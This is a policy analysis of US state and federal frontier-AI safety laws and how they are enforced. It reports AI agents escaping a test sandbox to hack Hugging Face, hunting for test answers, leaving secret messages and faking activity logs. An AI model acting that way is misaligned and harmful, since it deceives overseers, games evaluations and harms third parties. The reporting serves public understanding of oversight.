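Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". The amendments did follow the lobbying, but Wiener had other reasons to compromise.

He may have removed the perjury clause partly because he considered a civil penalty a good enough deterrent. But his other stated reason was that opponents had misrepresented the clause, so even by his own account, lobbying mattered. The opponents only had to make the clause more trouble than it was worth, even if he never believed that honest researchers would go to prison.

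A shortage of votes is a weaker explanation for the amendments. The Senate had passed SB 1047 almost unanimously in May 2024, and the Assembly passed the amended version in August with votes to spare, though some of those votes may have depended on the amendments. The bill was probably most at risk in the appropriations committee, which can stop a bill without explaining why. Anthropic addressed its proposals to the committee's chair, and Wiener made his biggest concessions there.

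The threat of a veto was more serious, because California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor since around 1980. The eight members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to Newsom on the day it passed the committee. In August 2024 his office would say only that he would judge the bill on its merits, according to the Los Angeles Times. Wiener therefore had to guess what might satisfy him, and winning a leading AI company's support was a sensible way to try.

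By 2025 Wiener knew why Newsom had vetoed the last bill and could follow the working group's advice on the next one, which is a good explanation for why SB 53 relies on disclosure. It doesn't explain the smaller penalty, because Newsom had called for "severe consequences" and the recommendations Wiener drew on were about transparency, reporting and evaluation. Newsom's staff may have asked for the cut in private, but the committee's staff attributed the cut to the bill's opponents, and no public document offers another explanation. Lobbying is therefore the most likely cause, even if the threat of a veto made Wiener more willing to accept the cut.

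The letters can't be the reason the public has no right to sue, because SB 1047 never included that right. Companies might have influenced the bill before Wiener introduced it. He published an outline and asked for comments in September 2023, five months earlier. He may have left out private lawsuits because he knew businesses would fight them, but the letters and bill texts contain no evidence of that.

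## How California's model spread to other states and to Congress

Much of the similarity between the three states' laws comes from copying, but New York didn't take its choice of enforcer from California's SB 53. In June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, New York's legislature had already chosen civil penalties sought by the attorney general. Governor Hochul later adopted California's definition of a large developer, most of its duties and its lower penalties. Illinois kept enforcement by its attorney general and added audits. By the summer of 2026, members of Congress were working from the same model, but their main bill would make it a crime to defy an emergency order and would let the US Attorney General pause a state's lawsuit.

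### The bill New York's legislature passed

The RAISE Act resembled SB 53 in some ways even before legislators began copying SB 53. In July 2025, both bills would have made developers report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, while a Michigan bill required no such reports (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The New York bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, summarises as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. SB 53 had no such ban, but SB 1047 had a similar one and used the same term. New York's maximum penalties also equalled SB 1047's for the cheapest model that bill covered. The New York sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, therefore probably worked partly from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. If so, New York's reliance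 on the attorney general did come from California, because SB 1047 also relied on the attorney general.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor has unusual power over a bill after it passes. By custom, legislators don't send her a controversial bill until she asks for it, so Hochul could wait until late December. If she had then done nothing, the bill would have died. She could also demand chapter amendments, which are changes the legislature agrees to pass after she signs the bill. MultiState says she has done this with roughly one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors. No law forces the legislature to keep such an agreement, but no legislature has backed out of one. By contrast, once SB 1047 reached Newsom, he could only accept the text or veto it.

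Hochul first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the wording of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, and negotiations stalled for a while. The table shows the outcome.

| Subject | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
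| What a developer must report | Incidents, and threats it believes are imminent | Only incidents that have definitely happened | Incidents it knows of or reasonably believes have happened |
| Test for which companies the law covers | Spending on computing | Revenue | Revenue |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban |

The sponsors also won a new state office to oversee developers, with broader authority than any California agency has under SB 53. They changed a few words that may matter more than they seem to. A developer must explain in "detail" how it handles each risk, while Hochul's text had asked how it approaches the risk. The attorney general can enforce a detailed framework more easily than a vague description of an approach, which is very hard to violate.

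In her signing message, Hochul objected that the original bill would have imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That is a reason to write clearer duties, but it doesn't explain why she also pressed for penalties 90 percent lower, since a clear duty is easier to punish fairly than a vague one.

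### Lobbying and the campaign against Bores

Berman and Oberfield say technology companies lobbied hard over the bill, and they attribute Hochul's softer approach to that pressure. The companies failed to get the 15-day reporting deadline but had more success in narrowing which events a developer must report. Gounardes complained that technology and venture capital firms were "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us".

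Hochul's first offer gives his complaint some support. Wiener had cut SB 53's penalties and removed its audits after businesses objected, so a governor who copied the finished act also copied those concessions, and companies didn't have to win them again in New York.

The industry also threatened to spend money against Bores, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews cites a November 2025 CNBC report that the committee would target Bores. The committee called his bill typical of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state rules that it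 said would help China overtake the United States in AI.

This threat probably had little effect on the bill's text. The legislature had passed the bill five months earlier, and Bores kept bargaining for stronger terms after the committee named him. The pressure to cut the bill back came from Hochul, and no public evidence connects her position to the committee's plans. The spending was more likely to influence legislators elsewhere, who could see what might happen to the sponsor of a similar bill.

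### Why the same law suited all sides

Companies wanted to write one framework and follow one set of rules. When Hochul signed the act, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended act, although OpenAI said it would prefer a single federal standard.

The word "patchwork" covers many unrelated laws, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. At most a handful of those concern catastrophic risks from frontier models.

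The case for uniformity is also much stronger for duties than for penalties. If New York required a different kind of safety report, a company would have to write two, but if it only set fines ten times as high, a company that complied would pay nothing extra. Companies had an obvious reason to want lower fines, but it wasn't the cost of complying with different laws.

Hochul could use California's law as political cover, because it is hard to argue that a law will drive AI companies out of New York when California, where most of them are based, already has nearly the same one. She described the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

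The sponsors preferred a weaker law to a veto, and a law like California's would also be easier to defend in court. But they didn't accept that states should go no further than California. Bores said that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had claimed. The negotiated law does go further than SB 53 on reporting and oversight, but on sanctions it adds only a higher maximum for repeat violations.

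### The threat of federal pre-emption

Throughout this period, President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to block state laws, through the annual defence bill, was failing by early December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

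Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can't cancel a state law. Pre-emption normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation made under one. Otherwise the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution. The most likely argument is that a state may not place excessive burdens on trade with other states. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that bills in California and New York risked imposing such burdens because their costs outside the state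 far outweighed their local benefits.

The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The argument is even harder to win when states copy each other's laws. A developer that has written a framework for California can publish much the same document for New York, so the second law adds little to its burden.

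Federal pressure has had more effect on states that acted alone. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that used the same computing threshold as California's and placed its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in revenue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. The letter doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by more than two to one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back next session.

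Colorado also retreated after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lawsuit can therefore change a state law before a court decides whether the challenge is valid.

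The California and New York bills had no new crimes or private lawsuits even before Trump signed his order, so none of this explains why the frontier laws lack them. The order may have made aligning with California more attractive to Hochul, but companies were already lobbying her heavily to do so.

### How Illinois added audits

The order didn't stop Illinois either. Legislators passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed it in July. The law combines California's exclusive enforcement by the attorney general with New York's ownership statements. It also adds a yearly independent audit, which could give the attorney general evidence that would otherwise be hard to get.

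Wiener had dropped outside audits from SB 53 less than a year earlier, but the politics of audits seems to have shifted since then. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, counted disclosure and outside auditing among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates supported. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been promoting to state and federal lawmakers a policy that includes outside evaluation. Both developments came after the Illinois vote, so they are only indirect evidence of who wanted that bill.

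Requiring audits was also easier to reconcile with the argument for uniform state laws than tougher sanctions would have been. A developer can commission one audit for Illinois and use it to reassure every other state. If Illinois had let its residents sue, a developer could have faced class actions there that it faced in no other state. Illinois had only recently limited its biometric privacy law because the law had produced such suits.

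### The first federal draft

On June 4, 2026, shortly after the Illinois vote, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bill that borrowed heavily from the states, with the same revenue cutoff for large developers, the same thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the same reliance on published frameworks. Licensed auditors would have inspected the companies every six months.

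Under the draft Great American AI Act, the US Attorney General would have sought the penalties, and state attorneys general could also have sought them "under certain circumstances", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

This last provision drew the most opposition. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO and other groups attacked its effect on state laws. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the freeze in a letter on June 16. Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills, with the safety rules in a bill of their own.

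### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

That bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license outside assessors. The Under Secretary could not fine anyone, so the bill keeps the states' arrangement, in which one official receives the information and another goes to court.

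| Breach | Who could act | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the duties on frameworks, audits, model reports or incident reports | The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and an injunction |
| Operating a frontier model without registering | The same officials | $10,000 a day |
| For the largest developers, obstructing or ignoring outside assessment | The same officials | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and an injunction |
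| Disobeying an emergency order | The US Attorney General | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and an injunction |
| Wilfully disobeying an emergency order, or directing someone else to | Federal prosecutors | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both |

Suppose again that a developer releases a model without the outside test its framework promised. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million for that violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could owe up to $60 million after two months if a court agreed that the violation continued for as long as the model stayed on the market without that test. The court could also order the developer to comply.

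The bill would cover some companies that the state penalties don't. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would include start-ups that spend heavily but have little revenue, which Bores and Gounardes had wanted to cover in New York. Smaller frontier developers could also owe penalties for breaking the duties that apply to them.

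The power to issue emergency orders has no equivalent in the state laws. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

The criminal penalty applies to defying one of these orders. It is harsher than SB 1047's perjury clause, but there is little risk that it would send an honest officer to prison for a wrong prediction, which was the main objection to that clause. Under the FRONTIER Act, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer wilfully disobeyed a written order specifying what to stop.

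A developer could still object that the Secretary might be wrong. Apart from constitutional challenges, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would run it. A developer that believed its model was safe would have to withdraw it for several weeks or risk the penalties.

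The bill gives the public no right to sue developers. It allows one kind of private suit, over death or serious injury caused by an assessor's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

### What would happen to state attorneys general

State attorneys general could no longer enforce their own states' frontier laws but could enforce the federal one. The July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors clearly intend this to cover existing state laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A state might still argue that its existing law isn't "new". The June draft's freeze would have expired after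 three years, but the July clause has no end date.

In return, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and then sue for the federal penalties. This could greatly increase the number of enforcers, because the attorney general of a state with no frontier law could join. If California opted in and wanted to sue over the skipped test, the case would proceed as follows:

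1. California's attorney general sends the complaint to the US Attorney General before filing it, or at the same time if earlier notice isn't feasible.
2. The US Attorney General may join the case, argue any point in it and appeal.
3. If the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, the court must put California's case on hold.
4. California may resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

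A federal administration that didn't want a company punished could therefore file its own case and pursue it slowly. It might also settle for a small sum, and the company would argue that the settlement barred California from proceeding. The president can fire the US Attorney General, while most state attorneys general are elected. The clause would keep a company from paying twice for one breach, but it would also weaken the main advantage of having many independent enforcers.

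The bill does less for employees than California's law does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but a skipped test that harmed nobody wouldn't normally count as one. California's ban on retaliation would probably remain in force, because it isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports by developers.

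### Anthropic's draft

By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill. According to a Politico report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. The department could block a release if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as this didn't affect the evaluators' independence.

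The main enforcer would be the federal Commerce Department, instead of an attorney general who sues for money after a violation. Commerce would in effect be the only agency that could stop a model. State attorneys general would lose little on this point, since the three frontier laws don't let them block a release.

Anthropic wanted the Frontier Model Division removed from SB 1047, but its new plan gives a government department more power than that division would have had. The company's position has changed less than it appears, because even in 2024 it accepted that the state should act against an imminent risk of catastrophe.

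### Where the federal bills stood in late 2026

Congress had enacted neither proposal by the start of December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

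In a summary released on November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says the main issue is whether the country has a "harmonized national approach", which a floor wouldn't guarantee.

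Which state provisions survived would depend largely on how courts compared state and federal law. If they compared each provision separately and Trahan kept the July penalties, the federal penalties would probably override the states' own, none of which increases with each day of a violation. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would also be weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline. States could keep their current provisions only where they were stronger than the federal ones, or pass tougher ones.

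Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

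## Whether attorneys general can enforce these laws

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after its AI agents hacked another company. The lawsuit shows that his office can sue a frontier developer quickly. But he sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and he hasn't announced any lawsuit or penalty under SB 53, which took effect in January. His office's main difficulty in enforcing SB 53 is finding out when a developer has broken its own framework, because no agency is responsible for checking.

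### Why legislators chose an existing office

An attorney general can start enforcing a law the day it takes effect, because the office already employs lawyers who sue companies for misleading the public, and it can demand documents before it sues. California Attorney General Bonta's office also had experience with the AI industry. It had overseen OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, and it published two legal advisories on AI that year. One of them, *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, warned businesses that they could be liable under tort, contract and other laws if their use of AI caused harm.

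Enforcing SB 53 also takes less technical judgement than enforcing SB 1047 would have. The attorney general compares what a developer promised with what it did, much as in a false advertising case, and doesn't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.

Under early drafts of SB 1047, a specialist body called the Frontier Model Division would have advised the attorney general on possible violations. Senator Wiener later removed the division, but the final bill kept a smaller version, the Board of Frontier Models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the board would have worked with the state's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance, update the list of covered models and set audit standards.

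SB 53 has no such board and divides the work among existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the act's definitions each year, and the attorney general sues. An earlier draft would also have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the act covered, but Wiener removed that power in September 2025. None of these offices is required to read the frameworks and check whether developers follow them. The Frontier Model Division might have been slow or clumsy, but it would have had a reason to look for violations before anyone complained.

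### Staff and money

The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervisors and five deputies. That list is the best public measure of what California can put into a frontier case, though other staff may be helping and the eight probably have other cases too.

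Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and test data for signs that its agents had misbehaved. The search used about 7,000 graphics processors and cost more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI expected it to take months. Two months at that rate would cost about $30 million. A state attorney general can't repeat a search like that, so the state depends on OpenAI to search its own data and hand over what it finds.

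Bonta is trying to build his office's expertise. In February 2026 he told Reuters about a new programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, Mediafax reports. But the state has to compete with AI companies for a small group of specialists. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, covers how to put SB 53 into practice. One of its thirteen writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Governor Newsom's working group on AI, now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

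States short of staff sometimes hire private law firms for a share of any money recovered, as many did against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Few firms would take an SB 53 case on those terms, because the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. SB 53's penalty clause also has no provision for legal fees, so the state could easily spend more on a difficult case than it won.

### How the attorney general would hear about a breach

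Suppose again that a developer releases a model without the outside biological weapons test it promised in its framework. The attorney general could learn of this from an employee, the company's published documents, or another state agency.

An employee's report is the most direct way for the attorney general to learn of a violation, because she can send it straight to the office. SB 53 helps make sure safety staff know they can do this by requiring developers to give them clear notice of their rights and have them acknowledge it every year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Even so, the state is relying on someone to risk her career to report a skipped test that hasn't hurt anybody.

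Outsiders can compare a developer's framework with the report it publishes when it releases a model. If the developer promised an outside test in the framework but doesn't mention one in the report, the attorney general has grounds to ask questions. The developer can leave out details to protect trade secrets, its security or public safety. But it has to describe what it left out and keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist when an investigator asks for it.

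The Office of Emergency Services is less likely to help in this case, because a skipped test isn't a critical safety incident. If the model later caused deaths, the developer would have 15 days to report them to the office, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement or another suitable authority if more people were in imminent danger. The office must review the report but doesn't have to pass it on. Under the act as published by CounselStack, it "may transmit" the report to other parts of government, and must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in the summer of 2025, incident reports would instead have gone directly to the attorney general.

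The office also receives a summary, normally every three months, of each large developer's assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The summaries could be valuable, since a model can do damage before its release. But the office must limit access to staff with a specific need for them, and the clause on passing reports to other agencies covers only incident reports and employees' reports. An attorney general who wanted the summaries might therefore have to demand them from the developer.

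### What she could demand and what she would have to prove

The attorney general would use an investigative subpoena to see a developer's test results, because SB 53 gives the office no special right to them. California law lets the heads of state departments issue these subpoenas before they sue anyone. A subpoena can require documents or testimony, and if a company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply.

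This can be slow if the company resists. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October 2026. Six weeks later, he filed a complaint alleging that the company had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Suing gives the state stronger tools, because its lawyers can then question employees under oath and ask the judge to settle disputes over documents.

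To win a penalty for the skipped test, the attorney general would have to show four things, each more likely than not:

- the company met the revenue and computing thresholds for a large frontier developer;
- its framework applied to this model;
- the framework promised the test;
- nobody ran it.

An attorney general should have little trouble showing that a company like OpenAI meets the thresholds. It could be harder to prove what the company had promised, because a developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish and explain a material change. The version on its website on the day of the release might therefore not be the one in force. A company that realised it had no time for a promised test could remove the promise before the launch and publish the change and its explanation afterwards. This would look bad, but the attorney general would struggle to show that the company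 had broken its framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

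OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. Its framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and it believed this one couldn't. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

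An attorney general could win this case by showing that the framework required the safeguards for every high-risk model. Lawyers are used to arguing about what a document means. OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading wouldn't necessarily protect it, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements, not failures to follow a framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, but they also tend to interpret narrowly any law that imposes penalties, and nobody knows which approach they would take to a framework. If a company could avoid a penalty because its framework was vague, other companies would have good reason to write vague ones.

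If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the model could work by itself for long periods. She would need technical experts, and even they would have trouble, because OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't rule the ability out, especially since an earlier, weaker model had led the world on a measure of it. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's confidence, but it doesn't prove that the model had the ability.

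Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced nothing about the allegation since. The office may have found no violation or decided the case was too weak, or it may still be working on it.

### The Hugging Face hack and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. The agents found a flaw in the supposedly isolated test system, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test.

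SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the hack, according to the Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. The usual explanation, which KQED gives, is that the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

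That explanation leaves out one type of incident. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The act makes an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the hack. It would still have had to show an increased risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, so Snow's reading is defensible, but not the only one possible.

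Wiener raised the threshold in September 2025 by amending the bill so that several types of incident are reportable only if they actually cause harm. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025.

A broader duty to report would still depend on the developer noticing the incident. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report and may never have to.

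Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the legislators responsible for the law can't tell, the public probably can't either. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. These publications should at least show whether either office has received any reports.

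### What attorneys general did about it

In an August 3 letter, sent before Bonta announced his investigation, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop running this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could do so safely. None of their states has a frontier AI law like California's. The attorneys general relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws, which let them threaten a lawsuit but not order OpenAI to stop.

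Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. He announced the subpoena in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The announcement names two new laws on chatbots and toys that he was ready to enforce but doesn't mention SB 53.

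He alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI broke the unfair competition law by misleading people about its safety precautions and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It also reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has ruled on any of this.

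Bonta hasn't explained why he didn't sue for SB 53's penalty, but he had good reasons to prefer the older unfair competition and nuisance laws. The main one is that those laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. He also doesn't have to connect each misleading statement to a catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's framework. And he avoids SB 53's good-faith exemption, because under the unfair competition law he generally has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead the public.

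SB 53 could still become part of the case, because a breach of it could support the unfair competition claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If any of those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the state might also have a claim for SB 53's penalty. It could find out whether they were from documents it obtains in the lawsuit.

The case also removes some of the doubt about whether an elected attorney general would sue such an important company. Bonta sued OpenAI even though California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

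The lawsuit is weaker evidence that Bonta could catch a breach nobody had heard about. Hugging Face detected the attack, and much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A company that had said less might have attracted less attention. OpenAI complains that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems, but Bonta hasn't announced a lawsuit against either. Four private groups did sue both, along with OpenAI and two other developers, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If companies conclude that openness leads to lawsuits, they may volunteer less. A compulsory reporting rule with a lower threshold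 would reduce that problem, because staying quiet would itself be a breach.

### New York, Illinois and the value of audits

New York and Illinois also leave the main penalty to the attorney general, but they give her different kinds of help.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that works alongside the attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
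| The agency's usual work | Disasters, security and cyber threats | Banks and insurers | Disasters and security |
| Fines it can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day over ownership statements | $1,000 a day over ownership statements |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |

California's choice of the Office of Emergency Services makes sense for emergencies. The office explains developers' SB 53 duties on the web pages of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that it treats frontier AI partly as a cyber threat. Its staff should know how to respond to a dangerous model that is out of control. They have less reason to care whether a company kept its written promises, which is what the attorney general needs to know.

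New York's department has more experience supervising companies. It has sent examiners into banks and insurers for years, and since 2017 it has required them to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. Its new AI office should therefore be better at spotting evasive answers, though like every agency it will need people who understand the models.

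Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. An auditor reviewing the framework would ask for the results of the biological weapons test and find that none existed. If the attorney general saw the audit, she would then have a witness with no stake in the dispute. But an annual audit could come nearly a year after the model's release, and the auditor may not want to upset the developer, who pays for the audit.

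The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much an audit depends on who sets its terms. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a detailed report on the hack in August, but only because OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which are the things an attorney general would most want to know.

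Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill would probably have given the state more information, because its yearly audits would already have begun. It is less certain that an audit in the spring would have found the flaw the agents used in the summer.

In 2026 California also passed SB 813, on independent verification of AI, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. Both could improve the evidence by making outside assessments more trustworthy. But they would help in an SB 53 case only if a developer had hired an assessor, the assessor had compared the developer's conduct with its framework, and the attorney general could get the results.

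### Whether prosecutors would need fewer resources

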